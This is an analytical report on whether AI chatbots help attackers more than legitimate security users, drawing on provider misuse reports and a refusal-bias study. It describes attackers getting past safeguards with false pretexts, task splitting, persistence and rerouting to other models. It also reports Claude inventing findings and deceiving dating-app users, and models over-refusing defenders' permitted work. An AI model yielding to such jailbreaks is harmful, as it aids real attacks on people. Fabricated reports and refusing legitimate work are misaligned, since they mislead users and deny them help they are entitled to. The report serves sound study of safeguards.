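# Why AI models may comply with attackers more often than with ordinary users: the explanations and the evidence

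## The question and the two groups it compares

The companies behind commercial AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train them to decline certain requests, including requests for help breaking into other people's computers. Since 2025, some of these companies have published accounts of hackers who got that help anyway, in a few cases for most of an operation. Security professionals sometimes get refusals when they use the same products for lawful work, and some of them say the safeguards seem to stop honest users while letting criminals through. Nobody has shown that this impression is correct, so there may be little to explain.

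In this report, an attacker is a person who uses an AI model to cause harm that its provider forbids, and an ordinary user is anyone with a legitimate purpose. Ordinary users include security professionals whose work resembles an attack, and the dispute is mostly about them.

The complaint was worded most sharply in November 2025. On November 13, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report about a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target roughly 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into a handful. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

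Dan Tentler, a founder of the security firm Phobos Group, didn't believe Anthropic's report of an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. He wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* also quoted him asking, "Why do the models give these attackers what they want 90% of the time", when everyone else gets flattery, stonewalling and hallucination (a paraphrase of his ruder wording). Tentler meant the question as a reason to doubt Anthropic, since he had just said that he refused to believe attackers could make the models do tricks that nobody else could. Taken literally, though, the question assumes that the models do comply more often with attackers, which is what he doubted.

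The complaint continued after that coverage. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat-intelligence group Talos, Bianco (2026) described restrictive models as a handicap for defenders whose adversaries work without such constraints. When hackers broke into the coding platform OpenCode that autumn, AI models first helped its staff investigate and then began refusing, according to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), which was based on an Axios story.

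### What the 90 percent figure counts

Anthropic's number is the share of completed tactical work that Claude did, but Tentler's "90% of the time" treats it as a compliance rate. Anthropic uses "tactical work" to mean the hands-on steps of an intrusion, such as scanning a network or sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved each escalation, and Anthropic estimated their part at 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. Calculating a compliance rate would require dividing by all the requests the attackers made, including those Claude refused.

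The model's share of the work can differ widely from its compliance rate. In a hypothetical case, an attacker sends 1,000 requests, the model completes 600 and refuses 400, and humans do 100 jobs by hand. The model has done 600 of 700 jobs, or about 86 percent, which falls within Anthropic's range. Its compliance rate is 60 percent. If the attacker instead sends 6,000 requests and the model refuses 5,400, with the same 100 jobs done by hand, the model's share of the work is still about 86 percent, but its compliance rate is 10 percent.

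Anthropic published no count of refused requests for this group and no matching figure for its other customers, so outsiders cannot derive a compliance rate from the 80 to 90 percent figure. It is also unclear what unit that figure uses. One worked example, in which Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review, suggests clock time, but elsewhere the report refers to effort or to operations. PC Gamer noticed that Anthropic's shorter web post of the same title says the AI performed 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign", with perhaps four to six human decision points in each campaign, and could not tell whether this was a rewording or a slightly different claim.

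Press coverage mostly interpreted the 90 percent figure correctly. Fortune (2025) reported it as the share of the attack's work that AI had executed. The academics consulted for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* argued over it as a claim about autonomy. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen found the figure hard to accept because chaining the phases of an attack without human checks remains difficult. She may well be right, but even if the true share were 50 percent, it would not measure how often Claude declined.

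The complaint is that a model answers a larger share of attackers' requests (*a*) than of comparable requests from ordinary users (*u*). Providers' case reports show only that *a* is greater than zero, and defenders' accounts of refusals show only that *u* is less than one. Both would be true if *a* were 0.2 and *u* were 0.9, in which case the safeguards would favour honest people by a wide margin.

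Requests are comparable only if the task is the same, and the two groups ask for different mixes of tasks. Suppose attackers mostly asked for routine programming, while testers mostly asked for exploit code (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). A model that refused exploit code more often would then comply with attackers at a higher overall rate, even if it treated both groups identically on every task. No published study appears to have given the same model the same requests on behalf of both groups.

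News stories that report attackers getting help alongside legitimate users being refused are easy to mistake for a study comparing the two groups. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported that testers got past the biological-weapons safeguards of three chatbots within five conversational turns, and also that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during an outbreak. These were different people making different requests in different conversations. Legitimate researchers have also got help with attacks. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with Claude's help, according to CBS News in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, reported that it took them under 72 hours. A single success,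 whether by researchers or by spies, can't establish how often models comply, but this one shows that criminals aren't the only people who get this kind of help.

### Agreement, ability and correctness

Only the stonewalling in Tentler's complaint is a form of refusal. A model refuses when it declines a task, either openly or by withholding the useful part. A model that hallucinates has taken on the task but confidently produces falsehoods. A model may also lack the ability to do a task, as when it tries to find a flaw in a program and fails. In each case users feel that they didn't get what they wanted, which is probably why people mention these problems in the same sentence.

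In the espionage campaign, Claude agreed to the attackers' requests after they had misled it about their purpose. It was able to find real weaknesses and write working exploit code, but its results were less consistently correct. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed. Because the attackers got hallucinations too, that part of the contrast in Tentler's question fails.

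PC Gamer took him to be asking about quality, and specifically why his own experience of these tools showed none of the sophistication that Anthropic described. On that reading, refusals are a side issue, and the answer may lie in what the attackers built around the model. The distinction between refusal and quality also matters in experiments. Researchers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given condition. If one grader counts any answer that isn't a refusal and another counts only answers that would work, they can get quite different rates from the same transcripts.

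### How a deployed chatbot comes to answer or refuse

Several pieces of machinery stand between a request and its answer, and any of them can produce what a user experiences as a refusal.

The central part of an AI system is the trained model, which generates text piece by piece in response to the text before it. Providers train it further so that it tends to refuse requests for, say, ransomware. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes its safety staff working with the training teams on which behaviours the model should and shouldn't show. The resulting tendency to refuse can vary with the wording of the request and the rest of the conversation.

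The system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation by the deployer, the business or developer that builds a product on the model. Deployers usually reach the model through an API, a programming interface that takes requests from software rather than from a chat window. One model can therefore power many products with different instructions. Deployers are also responsible for some of the policing. Anthropic advises its API customers to store an identifier with every call and to consider assigning one to each user, so that they can trace abuse to a person.

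Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that inspect requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic's can also intervene less visibly, by adding instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, flagged requests went to an older, less capable model, according to Lawfare. A user whose request was rerouted might see only mediocre work and blame the model's ability, unaware that a safeguard had been triggered.

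The last layer of safeguards operates on accounts. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns that look harmful only in aggregate. It can then warn a customer or close the account. The 2025 campaign ended roughly this way. Whether the safeguards failed depends on the layer, because the model had complied, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection and Anthropic banned the accounts over the following ten days.

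A jailbreak is any way of presenting a request that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The methods often aren't technical. A convincing lie can be a jailbreak, and Kumari's *Explained* lists assigning the model a role and breaking a request into smaller steps among the common kinds.

All of these safeguards have particular trouble with security work. An organisation hires a penetration tester to break into its own systems so that it can fix the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. Both the tester and the criminal need to get in by unexpected means, gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, points out that they also use the same tools and technical language, so it is rarely possible to tell from a single prompt which of them wrote it. The spies of 2025 relied mostly on open-source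 testing tools. Such requests are dual-use, meaning that the answers help both defenders and attackers. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic wrote that legitimate work is distinguished by who is doing it and under what authorisation. That authorisation is normally a contract outside the conversation, and anyone can claim to have one.

Providers choose how much of each kind of error to accept. Anthropic's post describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider band stops more attackers but also causes more over-refusal, which means refusing requests that the provider's own rules would allow.

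If two people send identical text, after the same conversation, through the same product and the same kind of account, the system cannot tell them apart, and they have the same chance of being refused. The kind of account matters because some providers now run verified access programmes, which relax safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Two people with the same chance of refusal can still get different outcomes. Professionals quoted in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) complained that the same request might get a full answer, a trimmed one or a refusal depending on the day. One person's success and another's refusal are therefore not evidence of different treatment. A real difference between the groups has to come from what they send, how often they try, or the route by which they send it.

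### The candidate explanations

1. Pretext. The attacker gives a false account of who is asking or why. In the 2025 campaign the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be carrying out defensive tests. If this is the main cause, an honest tester who tells the same story truthfully should get the same help.

2. Persistence. Attackers keep going after a refusal, and ordinary users give up or do the job another way. When investigators from the US Government Accountability Office tested four chatbots in spring 2026, their prepared opening prompts drew nothing dangerous, and follow-up questions got detailed attack plans out of all four in under 12 hours, according to РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini та Grok створили плани терактів у США*.

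3. Task splitting. The attacker divides a harmful project into steps that each look harmless when seen alone. A tester who openly describes the whole engagement puts all the alarming context in one place, and may pay for the candour.

4. System prompts and agent software. Many attackers no longer type into a chat window. They run agents, programs that call a model in a loop, give it tools and feed each result into the next request, under standing instructions that the attackers wrote themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the operating model of the 2025 campaign has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, helped by frameworks that anyone can download. The software may alter how often the model complies, or it may only make better use of the answers.

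5. Access route. The same underlying model can come with different safeguards depending on the product or the account, as Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Attackers also steal access. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, an intruder worked for about three weeks on an API key taken from a victim.

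6. Over-refusal of honest users. Here the cause lies with the people whom the safeguards stop by mistake. False alarms don't produce a gap by themselves, since an attacker who typed the same words would set off the same alarm. They produce one if attackers have learned to avoid the alarming words and defenders, who have no reason to hide anything, have not.

7. Selective reporting. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because only some cases become visible. An attacker whom a chatbot turns away leaves no victim and seldom makes the news. Anthropic states in its 2026 report that the cases in it are not typical misuse, only the most notable and novel it has found. Something similar probably happens among defenders, who have more reason to post about an infuriating refusal than about an afternoon when the model did as they asked.

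8. No real difference in compliance. The groups may meet refusals at the same rate for the same task and differ only in skill, or in what they count as success. Spies who try some 30 organisations and get into a few have had a good month, and the failures cost them little. A tester who owes a client an accurate report can't be so relaxed about an invented finding. Skill with chatbots may matter less than one would guess, though: the Accountability Office's investigators were posing as ordinary users, as Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* noted.

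In the earlier inequality, pretext, persistence, task splitting, agent software and access route would each raise *a*. Over-refusal lowers *u*, and also lowers *a* unless attackers find a way around it. Selective reporting changes what outsiders see of the two rates, but not the rates themselves. Several of these can operate at once. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers told a false story, split up the work and ran the pieces through agent software. That case can't show how much any one of these contributed, or whether Claude would have complied without it.

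## Case reports and account records from AI providers

Almost everything outsiders know about the 2025 espionage campaign comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002, using GTG (Generative Threat Group) as its label for anyone it finds abusing AI. Google and OpenAI publish similar case reports, and Anthropic has since released a study of several hundred accounts it banned. These documents are the best public evidence of how models respond to real attackers, but the providers chose what to include.

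### How GTG-1002 got Claude to work

People began each campaign by entering a target, such as a technology company, a chemical manufacturer or a government agency, and the attackers' software did most of the remaining work. According to Anthropic, the software used Claude to break the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing whether a stolen password worked, and gave each job to a separate copy of Claude. Each job looked legitimate alone, and the copy had no access to the wider plan. At its busiest, the system carried out several operations per second, far faster than anyone could type.

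The attackers still had to get past Claude's training at the outset, and Anthropic describes posing as security-firm staff as the key to doing so. It isn't clear how much the pose and the task splitting each contributed. If Claude divided up the attacks, as Anthropic writes in one place, then at least one copy of it had both the target and the plan in its input. Task splitting can't have hidden the project from that copy, so the pose probably mattered most there, while copies given only the smaller tasks might have complied without it. Elsewhere, though, Anthropic credits "orchestration logic" with keeping track of the attack, which could mean ordinary software. Anthropic also mentions no refusals during the campaign. It writes only that the attackers had to convince Claude, which doesn't establish whether they succeeded on the first attempt or after many.

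The attackers then had to check Claude's output. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw in a target's systems and writing code to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

### What the critics disputed

Many security researchers disliked the report, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained about the omission on Mastodon, and fellow researcher Daniel Card called the report a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. A researcher who writes as djnn said in a post quoted by The Stack that little in the report was verifiable, and found none of the details a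 threat report normally includes, such as the names of the tools and the addresses behind the attack. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that regulators would drive open-source models out of existence.

The complaint about indicators was fair. The Stack pointed out that the security firm Volexity had reported a month earlier on a suspected China-linked group that used language models, and had published indicators.

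Other critics doubted how autonomous the attack had been. Tools that connect AI agents to security software were already easy to get. heise online gave the example of Hexstrike, which lets agents run more than 150 security tools, and said such packages still need a lot of human intervention and expertise.

Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing detail, but not enough for an outsider to confirm the 2025 campaign. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) counts 30 techniques used by the group, spread across 13 of the 14 categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. It also reports that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security testing tools installed. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists internet addresses and domains for many of its newer cases.

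Evidence from Google, a competitor of Anthropic, makes a campaign like GTG-1002's more believable. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected Chinese group using Hexstrike and a second agent tool against a Japanese technology firm. This does not confirm Anthropic's estimate of how much the AI did. The critics' objections concern the AI's independence and the report's usefulness to defenders, and none of them is evidence that Claude refused the attackers' requests.

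### When attackers asked directly

The September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm, including hacking, surveillance, influence operations and weapons development. Anthropic released it on September 10, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Its remarks about refusals are scattered, usually a sentence or two per case.

One of those remarks comes close to giving a compliance rate. An Iranian attacker used free accounts to build spyware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but that its safeguards "performed less consistently" once the attacker broke the work into harmless-looking web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gave no figure for those sessions, so we can't calculate how much task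 splitting changed the refusal rate. The only refusal rate in the report is almost the reverse of the 90 percent in Tentler's question.

OpenAI described the same pattern in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It wrote that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" and that attackers mostly asked for things that were innocuous by themselves. In one case, a Russian-speaking attacker used several ChatGPT accounts. When the model refused to produce malicious code, the attacker asked for building blocks, pieces of code that could go into malware but also have other uses. OpenAI published no counts with these statements, and it has an obvious interest in saying that its models refuse consistently. Even so, two competitors with separate records reported that plainly worded requests tend to fail and that attackers get further with fragments.

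Anthropic also reported that a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work so that no single session revealed it. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed.

Anthropic mentions no disguise in some cases where attackers got help. Two units linked to Iranian security agencies asked Claude to profile people and write propaganda, and it refused the explicit requests. But the safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software, including one for a Firefox extension that harvested users' identities while posing as a prayer-times utility. A request for a browser extension looks much the same whoever makes it, so a legitimate developer would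 probably have got help too.

Refusing the worst requests doesn't necessarily stop an operation. A group aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to recruit informants among people in Syria with access to Uyghur armed units. Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas, but it translated the targets' replies as they came in and checked the dialect of the group's Arabic messages.

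### When attackers changed the story or kept trying

The clearest example of a refusal followed by help comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). A China-linked attacker asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into, and Gemini declined to give details. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which people practise hacking on systems built for the purpose, and Gemini gave useful answers. Google added in a summary that the attacker kept using the story for several weeks.

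Google's analysts noted that the same prompts would have been benign from a real contestant, so Gemini treated the attacker as it treats contestants. This suggests that a successful pretext makes a model as likely to comply with an attacker as with an honest user who explains the context, but no more likely. Models could still comply with attackers more often overall if honest users seldom explain themselves, which experiments on pretext could test.

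The other pretexts in Google's reports are harder to interpret. MuddyWater, an Iranian state-sponsored group, posed as a student with a final project or an author writing a paper after running into refusals while developing malware. Google didn't say how often that worked. Another group, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a senior security expert while it looked for flaws in routers. Google classed this as a form of jailbreaking, though plenty of ordinary users also tell chatbots to act as experts. Google reported no earlier refusal, so the persona may or may not have overcome one.

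In Anthropic's clearest example of persistence, from China, someone linked to a police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included measures such as coercive summonses and close monitoring. Anthropic didn't say whether the person had repeated the request, reworded it or added a false reason, and each would support a different explanation of why Claude complied.

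Other attackers bargained after Claude refused. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. When Claude identified one document as material for political defamation and refused to continue, the company negotiated milder wording and kept building. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking propagandist wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist settled for claims attributed to anonymous sources. Counting this case as a safeguard overcome would miss that the refusal left the attacker with a worse result.

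The most persistent effort, which did not involve hacking, came from an AI laboratory that wanted to copy Claude's hidden reasoning to train its own model. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique, and Anthropic's systems rejected the vast majority. Even a success rate of one in a thousand would have left the laboratory with a dozen techniques to reuse. It then built a larger campaign on the few that had worked. A penetration tester with a deadline is unlikely to make a similar effort.

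But attackers don't always persist. Computer Weekly, reporting on Google's January 2025 findings, described a state-backed group that asked Gemini for a tool to knock websites offline with floods of traffic. Gemini refused, and the group abandoned the session. Gemini had given the same group file-conversion code in one programming language but refused to provide that code in another. Honest users complain about this kind of inconsistency.

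In February 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). A refusal may only move the work to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observed that attackers may use different models at different points in their work.

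Anthropic found that a research platform's developers had automated sending prompts Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. The platform served virologists, some connected to military institutions, in countries where Claude isn't available. The developers set up the rerouting after Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Claude wrote much of the rerouting code because the developers had presented the job as a way to reduce over-refusal.

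It is debatable whether those virologists count as attackers. Anthropic stressed that it wasn't accusing the scientists in its biology cases of intending harm. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone, The Next Web reported. In two of the five biology cases, the classifier let nearly everything through by design. Anthropic had built it to stop novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were redesigning toxins and venoms.

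### When the provider mentions no jailbreak

In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio running more than 20 dating apps on Claude. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but over two weeks more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's system prompt resembled an ordinary companion app's. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user disclosed a serious illness and Claude's written reasoning mentioned the harm.

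That is a compliance rate near 100 percent, compared with roughly 10 percent for the Iranian attacker's direct requests. Both figures come from the same company's report and describe people misusing Claude. A single rate for "attackers" would therefore depend mostly on which attackers and requests it included.

The hacking cases in the September report are less informative than one would hope. Anthropic described five intrusion campaigns in detail and explained how the attackers used Claude, but not how they got it to agree:

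- Russian-speaking spies who attacked more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They had AI agents rebuild their malware whenever security products detected it.
- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search for passwords and keys left inside.
- A group in the Chinese province of Hunan, including two undergraduates, who targeted about 50 organisations.
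- A Russian-speaking criminal who attacked around 30 AI companies in four days and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach an unreleased Claude model.
- A French-speaking hacktivist who got into at least 14 of 42 political and media targets, working entirely on stolen API keys.

Anthropic may have left out the pretexts to avoid teaching them to other attackers, or the attackers may have needed none because each step looked like normal technical work. The criminal who targeted AI companies kept a scope file for each one, a document that legitimate testers also use to record what they may attack. Claude may have taken these files as a sign of authorised work, but Anthropic didn't claim that. The fact that Anthropic didn't mention a jailbreak is also weak evidence that there wasn't one.

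Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers' most common use of language models, for research and troubleshooting, "mirrors that of standard users". Some attackers are also ordinary users part of the time. A ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) from two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group behind a Russian drone project, and eight of them were used only for ordinary freelance work.

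The mix of tasks alone could produce a large gap in compliance between attackers and legitimate users. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 98 percent of routine technical requests and 40 percent of requests for exploit code, no matter who asks. An attacker whose requests are 90 percent routine would get answers to about 92 percent of them, while a penetration tester whose requests are 30 percent routine would get answers to about 57 percent.

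The table sorts the main cases by the explanation that fits the provider's account best. Several would fit more than one.

| Explanation | Case | Source | Refusals mentioned | Jailbreak mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext | GTG-1002 posing as security firms | Anthropic | None | Yes, along with task splitting |
| Pretext | China-linked attacker posing as a contestant | Google Threat Intelligence Group | One, then help | Yes |
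| Pretext | MuddyWater posing as students and authors | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Yes; later outcome unclear | Yes |
| Pretext | UNC2814's expert persona | Google Threat Intelligence Group | None | Yes |
| Persistence | "Stability maintenance" report in China | Anthropic | One, then help | Further prompting, no details |
| Persistence | Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | Several, some partial | Yes, milder wording |
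| Persistence | Laboratory copying Claude's reasoning | Anthropic | Most of 12,000 requests | Yes |
| Task splitting | Iranian spyware developer | Anthropic | Nine in ten direct requests | Yes |
| Task splitting | Yemeni weapons group | Anthropic | Many | Yes |
| Task splitting | Russian-speaking malware developer | OpenAI | Direct requests | Yes |
| System prompt | Dating apps | Anthropic | None | Misleading system prompt |
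| Access route | Virology platform | Anthropic | Yes | No, a switch to another model |
| None given | Iranian surveillance software | Anthropic | Explicit profiling and propaganda only | No |
| None given | Recruitment of informants in Syria | Anthropic | The most severe requests | No |
| None given | Five intrusion campaigns | Anthropic | None | No |
| Refusal held | Website-flooding tool | Computer Weekly | One, then the group left | No |
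| Refusal held | Campaign against Japan's prime minister | Bloomberg Government | Yes | No |

Counting the rows that fit each explanation would not show which explanation is strongest, because the providers picked these cases for their novelty and described the method of persuasion in only some of them.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has also published aggregate data. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each user had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue. In total, they recorded 13,873 observed actions across 482 techniques.

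Most of this activity was preparation. About 560 of the accounts, roughly two thirds, used Claude to develop malware, and a similar share used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to another inside a network after breaking in. The typical banned user was writing tools, so it would be misleading to treat GTG-1002 as the usual case of an attacker with a chatbot.

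About 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code. This figure alone doesn't show that Claude Code complies more readily than the chat window. We would also need to know how many attackers tried each product and failed, and what share of all comparable technical work is done in Claude Code. If honest programmers also do 80 percent of such work there, attackers are simply using the normal tool for the job. The selection of accounts may also have raised the figure, because Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to classify, and a long programming session probably leaves more detail than a few chat messages.

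The study's finding on interfaces concerns a risk score from 0 to 100. Guru and colleagues calculated it by adding three parts: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Because the parts are added rather than multiplied, someone who built working malware but had no known victim still scores for the first two parts instead of getting a zero. The score measures how worrying a case is, and Guru and colleagues point out that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

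Attackers who used only the chat window, only the API or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. The interface could still affect compliance, because the score describes only the attackers in the sample and not those who gave up. If the API refused half as many malicious requests as the chat window, for example, more attackers would get help through the API and more of its users might end up in the sample, but their average risk score could still be the same as that of the chat users.

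Guru and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.28 between technical sophistication and the rest of the score, which means that differences in skill were associated with roughly 8 percent of its variation (0.28 squared). This is slight evidence against the idea that attackers do well with AI because they are unusually capable, but the researchers didn't measure whether skilled people meet fewer refusals.

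The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed, but they also see a real change, with more attackers asking for help inside live networks. The trend does not show whether Claude became more willing to help or attackers made more ambitious requests.

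The study cannot compare attackers with ordinary users because it includes no ordinary users, and so has no record of security professionals asking for the same tasks. Guru and colleagues also did not publish how many requests Claude refused, and adding more banned accounts to the study would not fill either gap.

### What reaches the public

The visible cases can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 attackers try to use a chatbot and 10 percent succeed, while 100,000 defenders use it for security work and the model refuses 12 percent of them. Someone who sees only the 100 successful attackers and 12,000 refused defenders could conclude that the model complies with attackers more often, even though it helped 10 percent of attackers and 88 percent of defenders.

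The public hears only about the attackers who succeeded and the defenders who were refused. The 900 attackers who got nothing and the 88,000 defenders who got their answers have no reason to report it. The public cases therefore suggest that the model favors attackers, even though it helped 88 percent of defenders and 10 percent of attackers.

The example would give much the same impression if only one in a hundred refused defenders complained, because there would still be 120 complaints alongside 100 attacks. The same is true if the attackers' success rate is high. At 95 percent, there would be 950 successful attackers in the news, and attackers would now be doing better than defenders, but the visible record would still consist of attackers who succeeded and defenders who were refused. A reader of the news couldn't tell the two cases apart without knowing how many attackers had failed and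 how many defenders had been satisfied.

Providers can see some of the missing cases, but their internal files and published reports have biases of their own. A blocked request can start an investigation, as it did with the virology platform, so attackers who trigger the safeguards are probably easier to find than those whose requests seem routine. A provider's internal files may therefore contain too many refusals. Published reports have the opposite bias, because attackers who got nowhere are seldom notable. No provider has published enough for outsiders to tell which bias is larger.

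## Measurements of refusals met by legitimate users

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, tried to measure how often chatbots refuse to help people doing honest security work, which the providers' case reports leave out. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, they analysed 2,390 requests that students had typed while defending computer networks in a competition. By their count, the chatbots refused 12.2 percent of the requests.

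### Requests from a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students keep live systems running while professional hackers attack them, so everyone who typed a prompt was an authorized defender. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024 and long since superseded. The researchers looked at each prompt and answer separately, so we don't know how many students got help after rewording a refused question.

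Claude refused 19.5 percent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. There were 291 refusals among 2,390 answers. If every prompt had gone to all three models, there would have been three times as many answers, so each prompt seems to have gone to only one model. If so, the refusal rates could differ partly because the models got different questions.

The models most often refused requests about system hardening, which means making a computer's settings more secure, at a rate of 43.8 percent. They refused 34.3 percent of requests about malware analysis, 22.7 percent about vulnerability assessment, 18.9 percent about incident response and none about log analysis.

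Campbell and colleagues also searched the prompts for 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and for signs that the user had permission, such as "authorized" or "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise). Prompts with either feature were refused more often. The percentages in the table are theirs, and the counts are inferred from them.

| Prompts | Refusal rate | Implied count |
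|---|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% | 36 of 118 |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% | 255 of 2,272 |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% | Uncertain |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% | Uncertain |
| Attack vocabulary and authorisation | 50.0% | 5 of 10 |
| Attack vocabulary, no authorisation | 28.7% | 31 of 108 |

The authorisation result is surprising, since one would expect a model to be more helpful to somebody with permission. Campbell and colleagues suggest that attackers claim authorisation so often that models have learned to distrust the claim.

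### How few prompts some of the rates rest on

The appendix lists the search terms but not how many prompts fell into each group. These counts can be inferred from the published percentages. There were 291 refusals among 2,390 prompts, and the refusal rates of 30.5 percent with attack vocabulary and 11.2 percent without it are possible, after rounding, only if 118 prompts contained attack vocabulary. Of those 118, 10 must have included a statement of authorisation and 108 must not have, because no other whole numbers give refusal rates of 50.0 and 28.7 percent. A chi-square test (a standard test of whether a difference could be chance) on the inferred counts for vocabulary gives 37.2, close to the published value of 37.3.

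The study's 50 percent refusal rate for defenders who used attack vocabulary and said they had permission probably represents five refusals out of ten prompts. Two fewer refusals would have made the rate 30 percent, about the same as for the other prompts with attack vocabulary. The 95 percent confidence interval for five out of ten is roughly 19 to 81 percent. Campbell repeated the finding in his blog post as the highest refusal rate in the dataset but did not give the number of prompts.

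The difference between 30.5 and 11.2 percent is more reliable, because with 118 prompts it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the attack words can't account for most of the refusals, because by the inferred counts, 255 of the 291 refusals, or seven in eight, were replies to prompts containing none of the 11 words.

Another analysis in the paper supports this. The researchers trained programs to predict which prompts a model would refuse, and scored each program by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A program that used only attack words and statements of authorisation scored 0.572, and one that used embeddings, numerical summaries of each prompt's overall meaning, scored 0.827. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models react more to how close a prompt is in meaning to harmful requests than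 to single words. That is plausible, but embeddings also capture topic and style, so the score doesn't establish what the models were reacting to.

The number of prompts in each task category is also unknown. The 43.8 percent refusal rate for system hardening could mean 7 refusals out of 16 prompts or 14 out of 32. A program given only the task category scored 0.569, barely better than guessing, which suggests that the categories with high refusal rates contained few of the prompts.

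### What counted as a refusal

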